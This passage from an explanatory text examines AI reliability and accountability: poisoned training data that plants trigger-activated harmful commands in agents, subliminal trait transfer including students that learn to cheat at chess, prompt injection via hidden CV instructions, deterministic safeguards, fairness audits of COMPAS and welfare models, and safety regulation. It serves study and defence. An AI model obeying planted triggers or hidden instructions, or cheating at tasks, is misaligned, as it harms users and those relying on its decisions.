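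These results don't confirm the figure of 250 documents. The table is for poison that made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens, while Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. At the smallest amount that Hu and colleagues tried, about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes ran the command. The rates also count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works, which makes them higher than they would be for a single attempt. That is a fair measure if an agent meets the trigger often, but it overstates the risk if the agent meets it rarely.

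Larger models were easier to poison in the experiment above, but not in every experiment. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used poisoned public discussions to make models prefer one name over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Later training may erase a slight preference more easily than a response to a specific trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore probably varies with the kind of attack.

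In all these experiments, the tampering changes the model's weights. If a trigger makes a harmful command the most probable continuation, greedy decoding will produce that command every time the trigger appears.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues suggests that developers can't always prevent such problems by reading the training data and removing anything suspicious. The researchers told an LLM, the "teacher", that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" LLM on those numbers. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the teacher's favorite more often than before. The researchers called this subliminal learning and reported that harmful tendencies could pass in the same way.

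van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the test independently with three smaller models. It worked clearly in Alibaba's Qwen and less strongly in Google's Gemma. In the most striking case, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher mentioned Donald Trump in 0.06% of answers about politicians. One whose teacher had instructions to love him did so in 78%. The French model Ministral showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became *less* likely to name the animal their teacher loved.

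An auditor who read the teacher's lists of numbers would find nothing to object to. For one animal, van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though a more powerful test might do better.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect is fragile. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The researchers found that traits passed best when this addition was medium-sized, and not at all when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but in 12.9% when the instruction was missing.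 The original model's rate was 8.9%.

They also varied the teacher's temperature. A preference for cats passed most strongly when the teacher always chose its most probable token, so the effect doesn't require random output, though a preference for eagles passed better with some random sampling. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to the few places where a teacher with the trait and one without it would choose different numbers. When Schrodi's team left those places out of the training, the trait no longer passed.

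A teacher model can pass its preferences to a student model through ordinary sentences as well as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased sentences without changing their meaning. Two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the student, two weakly and one not measurably. The experiment used a single small model, and only a sample of flagged paraphrases was checked by hand.

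Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that more complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student was trained only on numbers, but it answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's. They made another teacher cheat in a chess game that it could not otherwise win. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before fine-tuning.

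In a third test, the teacher had learned an arbitrary mathematical function. The predictions of a student trained on words sampled from the teacher explained none of the variation in the function's values, while those of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step explained 38%. Random sampling weakened the transfer here because it discarded information that the fixed probabilities contained.

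All of these student models were trained with LoRA, so the results do not address Nief and colleagues' objection that full fine-tuning removes the effect. Cloud and colleagues also found that the preference for owls did not pass between models with different origins, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The danger is therefore greatest when a company trains a model on text from a closely related model, as developers often do to make a cheaper version.

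### Instructions hidden in the input

An attacker who can't change the training data may still be able to put text where an LLM will read it. Suppose a recruiter asks an LLM to score job applications, and one applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the LLM to approve the application. If the LLM follows that instruction, this is a prompt injection.

In December 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on computer security, published an analysis by one of its technical directors, who signs as David C. The title compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which somebody types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers can prevent the older attack completely because databases can keep commands and data apart. They mark whatever arrives through the form as data, so the database never executes it.

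David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that LLMs have no boundary between instructions and data. When a recruiter asks an LLM to assess an applicant's CV, the model receives the instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens, which it uses to compute probabilities for the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to favor the recruiter's instructions or by marking the CV as data. But the marks are more tokens in the same sequence, and the training only changes probabilities. He expects that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Filters that block known phrases are weak because an attacker can always find another wording.

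He does not mention temperature, but the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities shows why lowering the temperature would not help. Suppose the model chooses between "approve" and "reject", and "reject" has a raw score of 2. For an honest CV, the model gives "approve" a score of 1, and the hidden sentence raises this to 3.

| Temperature | "Approve", honest CV | "Approve", hidden sentence |
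|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| Greedy decoding | never | always |

The attack changes the scores, which the model computes before any random draw. In this invented example, the attack always succeeds under greedy decoding. A weaker sentence that raised the score of "approve" only to 1.9 would never succeed under greedy decoding, but it would succeed in almost half of the runs at temperature 1. Removing the randomness therefore stops some attacks and makes others succeed every time. It also lets an attacker with a copy of the system test in advance whether an attack will work.

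### Fixed rules around the model

Since the model may always be open to persuasion, David C advises developers to limit what it can do. He recommends deterministic safeguards outside the LLM, meaning ordinary program code that allows or blocks actions by fixed rules. One simple rule, from an online discussion between two programmers, is that an LLM reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads emails from strangers could then use only the tools that a stranger may use.

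Suppose a separate program lets the customer-service agent refund at most $50 per order, and only to the card that paid. Even an attacker who controlled every word the agent wrote could not get more than that or send the money elsewhere. The limits hold whether the agent misbehaves because of a hidden instruction, a backdoor from poisoned training data or an unlucky random draw. Similarly, an agent without permission to run programs from the internet could not carry out the attack that Hu and colleagues tested, whatever triggered it.

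An LLM under greedy decoding is also deterministic, but determinism alone doesn't provide a similar guarantee. The refund rule is useful because it is short enough for people to read and, if necessary, for a verifier to prove what it never allows.

The rule also affects honest customers. If 4% of them are owed more than $50, 40 of every 1,000 requests have to go to a human, and a lower limit would send more. These figures are invented, and David C gives no measurements of how many attacks such rules stop or how much useful work they prevent. The argument for such rules is strong where the worst outcome is an action a program can recognize, such as making a payment or deleting a file. He adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool for it.

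Rules help much less when the harm comes from an action the system is supposed to take. The recruiter's LLM has to be able to give high scores to do its job. A program can check that the score is between 0 and 100, but not whether a 95 reflects the applicant's experience or the hidden sentence.

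## Audits of systems in use

An auditor can check whether a system's scores measure what they should by comparing thousands of them with what later happened to the people scored. A single score of 95 isn't enough to tell whether an applicant earned it. Journalists and researchers have audited systems used by courts, hospitals and city governments in this way. The best-known audits examined systems that give each person a fixed score, so random output can't explain their findings.

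### COMPAS and its critics

When the police in Broward County, Florida, book people into jail, most of them answer a questionnaire. COMPAS combines the answers with criminal records and returns a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that the person will reoffend. The county uses the score mainly to decide whom to hold before trial. In 2016, ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with court records to see who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and gives these results:

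| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share of all defendants who were rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate: share rated higher risk among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate: share rated low risk among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Precision: share rearrested among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe (now part of equivant), responded with the figures in the last row, which show that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. ProPublica accepted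 that the precision was about the same for both groups but repeated that the error rates differed.

Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four rates are tied together by

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

where FPR is the false-positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. The formula comes from counting people. Take two groups of 1,000, and suppose that a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.35 in both, but half of group A reoffends and only 30% of group B.

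| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, rated higher risk (65%) | 325 | 195 |
| Others rated higher risk, if precision is 0.6 | 217 | 130 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 217/500 = 0.43 | 130/700 = 0.19 |

Group A has more people who reoffend, so the tool correctly flags more of them. To have equal precision, it must also raise more false alarms in group A, and these fall on a smaller number of people who don't reoffend. If the base rates differ, no tool can have equal precision, equal miss rates and equal false-positive rates, unless it never raises a false alarm or misses everyone who reoffends. Moving the cut-off doesn't help. Some critics of ProPublica had suggested counting only scores above 7 as high risk, but Chouldechova found that the error rates still differed clearly at that cut-off.

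Base rates account for only part of the gap in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same precision and miss rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, the formula would give Black defendants a false-positive rate of 38%, rather than the 45% that ProPublica measured. The rate for white defendants was 23%. The rest of the gap arises mostly because COMPAS missed fewer of the Black defendants who were rearrested. A lower miss rate comes with a higher false-positive rate unless precision improves enough to compensate.

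The formula would also hold for a tool that decided partly by lot, since it uses only counts of people, not how the tool arrived at its ratings. So making outputs repeatable or random can't end the dispute. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. A judge who reads a score wants it to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who wouldn't reoffend wants the same chance as anyone else of avoiding a false alarm.

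The data record arrests, so if the police watch one group more closely, its base rate will be too high as a measure of crime. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that the two-year data mistakenly kept too many of the people who were rearrested, which makes the base rates and the precision too high. The mistake hardly affects the false-positive and miss rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

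### Predicting cost instead of illness

ProPublica could measure a gap but not explain it. According to its article *Machine Bias*, Northpointe said that education and employment count toward the score but withheld the calculations as proprietary. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on better access to a commercial system that a large US hospital used. That access covered the system's input data, its scores, the patients' later health records and, most importantly, a description of what the developers had trained it to predict.

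The system selects patients for a program that gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The hospital automatically identifies patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the program, and asks the doctors of those above the 55th to consider it. The system does not use race as an input, but at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

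The developers had trained the system to predict how much a patient would cost the following year, reasonably assuming that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors may all contribute. The system therefore underestimated Black patients' needs because it predicted their costs accurately, and an auditor who compared only predicted and actual costs would have found little wrong with it.

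To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
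| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share. It made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 26.9%.

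The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers kept the same inputs and training process but changed the target to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The fault came from the target people had chosen before training began, and running a patient's record through the original system again would only have repeated the misleading score.

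### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam began using a model in 2018 to decide which welfare cases to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so wrongly flagging someone does harm. As van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained enough information from the city to run the model on anonymized data about residents. The newsroom found bias against women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch, among other groups, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Rotterdam, which no longer uses the model, told the journalists that it had never run code to check for such bias.

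Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which people can read in much the same way as a neural additive model, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city also consulted outside experts, published its methods and let journalists examine the system. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

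| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, which group appears disadvantaged depends on the measure. The first three rows show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows one for Dutch applicants. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

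It then corrected the model by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse for cases that had not. On a set of earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. However, full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be flagged by mistake, and the correction widened that difference.

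In mid-2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on all incoming applications for about three months. The bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to face a needless investigation. Women were 22% more likely than men to face one, although the first version had been biased against men. The city had hoped for fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but the number of investigations mostly rose and the success rate barely changed. In November 2023, the city announced that it was shelving the project.

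Lighthouse Reports explains why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on such data will flag too many people unless somebody raises the cut-off, which the city could easily have done. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Part of it may be due to who happened to apply in those months. In the pilot, women and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged, as they had been in caseworkers' earlier decisions, and this similarity may also matter. Investigators decide which flags were mistakes, so their habits can affect both the training data and the measurement of bias.

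The model's readability didn't prevent any of this. People could see how much each fact added to an applicant's score, but the share of false alarms in a group also depends on who applies and which of their applications contain errors. Nobody can work out that share from the model alone, so it became clear only in the pilot.

The audit also did not address the strongest objection from welfare recipients. The council that represents them wrote in 2022 that running every applicant through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The objection would also apply to a model with equal error rates for every group.

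### Language models that choose between applicants

With LLMs, an auditor has to separate a steady gap between groups from variation between runs. Suppose an LLM reads the same CV under two different names and, in the long run, recommends an interview 55% of the time for the first name and 45% for the second. If an auditor sends each version 20 times, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the auditor could easily miss the 10-point gap. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes about 200 runs per name.

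Greedy decoding would remove this variation but could badly distort the gap. If the model answers with one word, yes or no, it would always invite the first name and never the second, so the gap for this CV would grow from 10 points to 100. For another CV, with rates of 75% and 65%, it would always invite both names and the gap would disappear.

Auditors measuring the average gap can also use many different CVs instead of many repetitions. In a 2025 test, David Rozado asked 22 LLMs to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time. The models chose the woman in about 57% of cases. Two presentations are too few to show whether a model would choose the same person again, but over tens of thousands of choices, the effects of random sampling largely cancel out. The models also tended to prefer whichever CV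 came first. An applicant who doesn't know the order may mistake this preference for randomness, but a model can have it even under greedy decoding.

In a 2026 experiment, Bone and colleagues found that finished models shared a bias against older applicants. They ran each comparison 20 times per model. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten finished models turned the person down in most runs, and 17.3% of applicants were excluded. Random draws are very unlikely to have produced this result. If every choice were an independent coin toss, a single model would turn a given applicant down in most runs 41% of the time, but nine or more of the ten would do so only about 0.2% of the time.

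The two audits measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Rozado measured an average preference between men and women, while Bone and colleagues looked for people whom nearly all the models reject. Small changes to the task can matter more than the number of runs, because repeating a simple test doesn't show how a model behaves in a more realistic one. In 2025, Karvonen and Marks found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple hiring tests but stopped working when the tests included realistic details, such as a description of the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female applicants.

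### What an auditor may examine

The audits of fixed-score systems succeeded to different degrees largely because the auditors could examine different things.

| System | What the outsiders had | What they established |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Scores and later arrests | The size of the gaps, but not how the score works |
| Rotterdam's fraud model | The model and anonymized data | Which groups got higher scores |
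| The hospital's system | Inputs, scores, health records and the prediction target | The gap, its cause and a way to reduce it |
| Amsterdam's fraud model | The model, documents and totals that the city calculated | How the gaps changed from the first version to the pilot |

Without the formula, outsiders can guess wrongly about how a score works. Researchers who later reconstructed part of COMPAS from its scores reported that risk didn't seem to change with age in a straight line, although the developer's guide suggested it did. An analysis that relied on the guide could have mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race.

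In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that access to outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit of an AI system. An auditor who can only send inputs learns little about untried inputs, can't test a model separately from the filters around it, and has to rely on explanation methods that may be wrong. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with handwritten digits. They can also look for concepts inside the model or train it a little further to see whether a dangerous ability reappears. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documents, including descriptions of the training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

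The hospital case supports the argument for access to documents more than the argument for access to weights. The weights correctly calculated expected costs, so an expert could have studied them without finding an error. The cause was obvious to anyone who compared the prediction target with the program's purpose. But outputs are not enough to detect hidden backdoors, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some models even the weights and training data are insufficient.

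Developers have reasons to limit access. Competitors could copy a published model, and criminals could remove its safeguards. Training data may contain personal information. Applicants who know exactly how a score is calculated may be able to manipulate it. These are better arguments against publishing a model than against showing it to an auditor bound by confidentiality. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the developer's premises or use an interface that runs their tests on the weights without giving them the weights.

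Amsterdam tried something similar. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust these totals, though they saw no sign that they were false. But when the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce its original division of the data into training and test cases, and some results differed from those in its earlier report. Such a division is usually random, and can normally be repeated with a saved seed and an unchanged copy of the data. Better control of randomness would have made this audit more reliable, although it would not have made the model fairer.

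Published documents can also be out of date. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, was last changed in September 2025. It lists Smart Check as "out of use" but still claims that the model can judge better than staff which applications deserve investigation. It also says the pilot ran from April to July 2023, whereas Lighthouse Reports says June to August.

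### Is it still the same model?

An audit applies only to the version that the auditor tested, and the provider may have replaced that version since. If a credit scorer's outputs are repeatable, the auditor can save 1,000 test applications with their scores and resubmit the applications every month. Any changed score shows that something in the system has changed, but even if all the scores match, the system may now score applications unlike those 1,000 differently.

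This comparison fails for most chatbots, because even an unchanged model can word its answers differently each time. The auditor has to compare how often each kind of answer appears instead. Suppose a model used to refuse a certain request 10% of the time and now refuses it 20% of the time. In 20 runs before and 20 after, the auditor would expect two refusals and then four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 runs each, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, and the difference is nearly three times its standard error.

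Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a more general test in 2024 that doesn't require the auditor to know what might have changed. The auditor collects texts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service, then compares the average similarity of two texts from the same source with that of two texts from different sources. If the model is the same, the two averages should be about equal. To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly divides all the texts at random into two new groups and recalculates the difference. The researchers applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution of texts from the weights Meta had published.

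A service can fail the test without being worse or less safe, for example because the company stored the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model or a saved set of earlier answers for comparison, and a dishonest provider that recognized the test questions could send them to the old model. Random output makes this monitoring more expensive because each comparison takes many runs. Repeatable output would reduce the cost, but the provider could still deceive the auditor in the same way.

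### What the person scored must be told

Audits look for patterns across many people, but individual applicants also have rights. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what a company has to tell them (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions, and she said she hadn't received it.

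The court ruled that the company responsible for the assessment must explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs her interest against the company's. National law can't let trade secrets override the right to an explanation in every case.

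The court requires a very different explanation from the complete one in Suzuki and Wang's theorem. A copy of the model's weights would be completely faithful in their sense but useless to the woman. The court's suggestion is closer to Barceló and colleagues' question about the smallest change that would reverse a decision, although the company may not have to find the smallest change. If the score is repeatable, the company only needs to run the model once more with a higher income to say what would have happened. If an LLM sampled its decision, the result of one more run could differ by chance, so the company would have to run the model many times with each income and report how the probability of approval changed.

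The right applies to decisions made by automated means, so officials can reply that a person made the final decision, as Amsterdam does in its register entry. But the same court held in an earlier case, in 2023, that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so the reply becomes weaker the more readily staff follow a score.

An explanation of a single decision also can't reveal a difference between groups. A Black defendant in Broward County who learned which answers had raised his COMPAS score would not have learned that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend. ProPublica needed the records of thousands of defendants to find that difference.

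## Safety approval and accident investigation

Audits usually examine systems that people already use. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices want evidence that a system is safe before people use it, and investigators try to find the cause when one fails. If random output were the main obstacle to safety, we would expect regulators to prohibit it and investigators to name it as a cause of failures.

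### What regulators ask for

Aviation engineers normally trace each software requirement to the code that implements it and to a test that checks it. They can't do this for a neural network, even one that always returns the same output for the same input, because nobody wrote its weights to meet particular requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acknowledges on its *Technical Discipline* page that traditional design assurance is not enough for machine learning.

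The FAA separates "learned AI", whose training ends before it enters service, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in use. FAA slides (2024) describe the results of learned AI as deterministic algorithms, while the agency's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* refers to the "evolving, non-deterministic nature" of AI algorithms. The slides' description is correct for a fixed network on hardware that always adds numbers in the same order. The research plan's description fits systems that keep learning, although even those can be deterministic at any given moment.

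For safety approval, whether an AI system changes after testing matters more than whether its outputs are random. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that AI that keeps learning in use may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile. If 1,000 aircraft each adapted to their own flights, they would soon be running 1,000 different models, none of which the regulator had tested. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes proof of safety a condition of use, but it is a plan for developing methods and sets no general rule that systems must be repeatable or explainable.

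The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published more detailed guidance in March 2024. Its "learning assurance" consists of checks on the training data, the training process and the finished model, and it assumes that training ends before approval. Developers have to show that slightly different training data would not produce a very different model, and that small changes to the input would not change the output too much. These requirements go beyond repeatability. Each of the models Cooper and colleagues trained on the COMPAS data would repeat its own predictions, but the models disagreed about many defendants.

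The EASA guidance also has chapters on explainability and on the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. An explanation has to suit the person who needs it. A pilot with four seconds to react can't use the information an engineer would want a month after a failure. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications based on the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reports that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

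Makers of medical software want to retrain their models when they get better data. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lets them include a plan for future changes in the device's marketing application. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, says the plan describes the intended changes and the methods for developing and testing them, and assesses their impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a change covered by the approved plan needs no new marketing application.

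Suppose a company sells a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease. It could plan to retrain the classifier on pictures from a new camera, and promise to release the new version only if it detects at least 90% of diseased eyes in a separate set of those pictures. Testing on the new camera's pictures would matter because D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained versions of such a classifier varied more on an unfamiliar type of camera. The plan controls the change from one version to the next, but it doesn't require identical outputs or an explanation of how the classifier recognizes disease, though FDA reviewers can ask about both when they assess the device.

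The EU AI Act of 2024 covers many more kinds of system. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The definition allows but doesn't require the system to adapt after deployment, and it doesn't mention randomness, so a credit scorer with fixed weights counts. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

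A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its outputs. It must also keep logs and perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. A chatbot that varies its wording can still perform consistently if its error rate stays the same. Developers must also guard against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. A system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes its developer planned at the first one, which is similar to the FDA's approach.

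These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. For stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* lists 2 December 2026 as the date by which providers of existing systems that generate text, pictures or sound must meet a separate transparency duty to mark content as artificial. Marking content this way doesn't explain why a system produced it.

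| | Must outputs be repeatable? | Must someone be able to explain them? | May the model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | It asks for stability rather than identical outputs | Yes, in a form that suits the user | Training ends before approval |
| FAA roadmap | No general rule | No general rule | It treats fixed and learning systems separately |
| FDA change plan | No | No | Yes, as the approved plan allows |
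| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, but performance must be consistent | Yes, enough to interpret the outputs | Yes, if planned at the first assessment |

Aviation regulators have mostly dealt with fixed models and have had little reason to ban random output, so the lack of a ban is weak evidence that it is harmless.

### How many tests are enough

Regulators can't ask for a test of every situation, and formal verification works only for small networks or narrow properties. For everything else, regulators have to infer a failure rate from a sample of situations.

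As with repeated runs of one prompt, if each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the probability of no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, by what statisticians call the rule of three.

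In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would therefore have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. The last column of the table assumes 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

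| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.6 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

One death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it isn't too high, requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet of 3,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in five months, but the people on those roads would be exposed to the risk before anyone had shown that it was acceptable.

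Making the car's software deterministic doesn't reduce the number of test miles needed. The table shows a tester's chance of seeing at least one failure with each of two hypothetical cars. One always fails in the same 0.1% of situations and handles the rest perfectly, and the other has a 0.1% chance of failing in any situation.

| Test | The same 0.1% of situations always fail | Every situation has a 0.1% chance of failure |
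|---|---|---|
| 3,000 randomly chosen situations, once each | 95% | 95% |
| One randomly chosen situation, 3,000 times | 0.1% | 95% |

One run of the deterministic car shows what it does in a given situation, so repeating the run adds no information. The tester still has to sample as many situations as before. The uncertainty now comes entirely from which situations the car will meet.

The estimate also holds only for the conditions the tester sampled. Suppose a car makes a serious error on 1 in 10,000 trips by day and 1 in 100 by night. If 1% of the test trips were at night, the average rate is about 0.02%. If customers then make half their trips at night, the rate rises to about 0.5%, 25 times as high, even though the software hasn't changed. A software update causes a similar problem, because the old version's miles count as evidence for the new one only if engineers can show that the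 update doesn't affect safety.

LLM agents make representative testing harder because their tasks vary in length. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, it will take at least one in about 1% of 10-step tasks and about 63% of 1,000-step tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of a long-running model during limited use by the company's employees. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured these failures. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

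### Safety cases

When tests are not enough, engineers can combine them with other evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

Take the customer-service agent that handles refunds. Its operator might divide the claim that it is safe enough into three smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

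- The agent can't refund more than $50 per order or send money to the wrong card. The evidence is the short program that blocks such payments, and a proof that it works.
- The agent gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The evidence is 3,000 sampled conversations without dangerous advice.
- Staff will notice if the agent gets worse. The evidence is a trial in which the operator deliberately introduced faults and staff found them.

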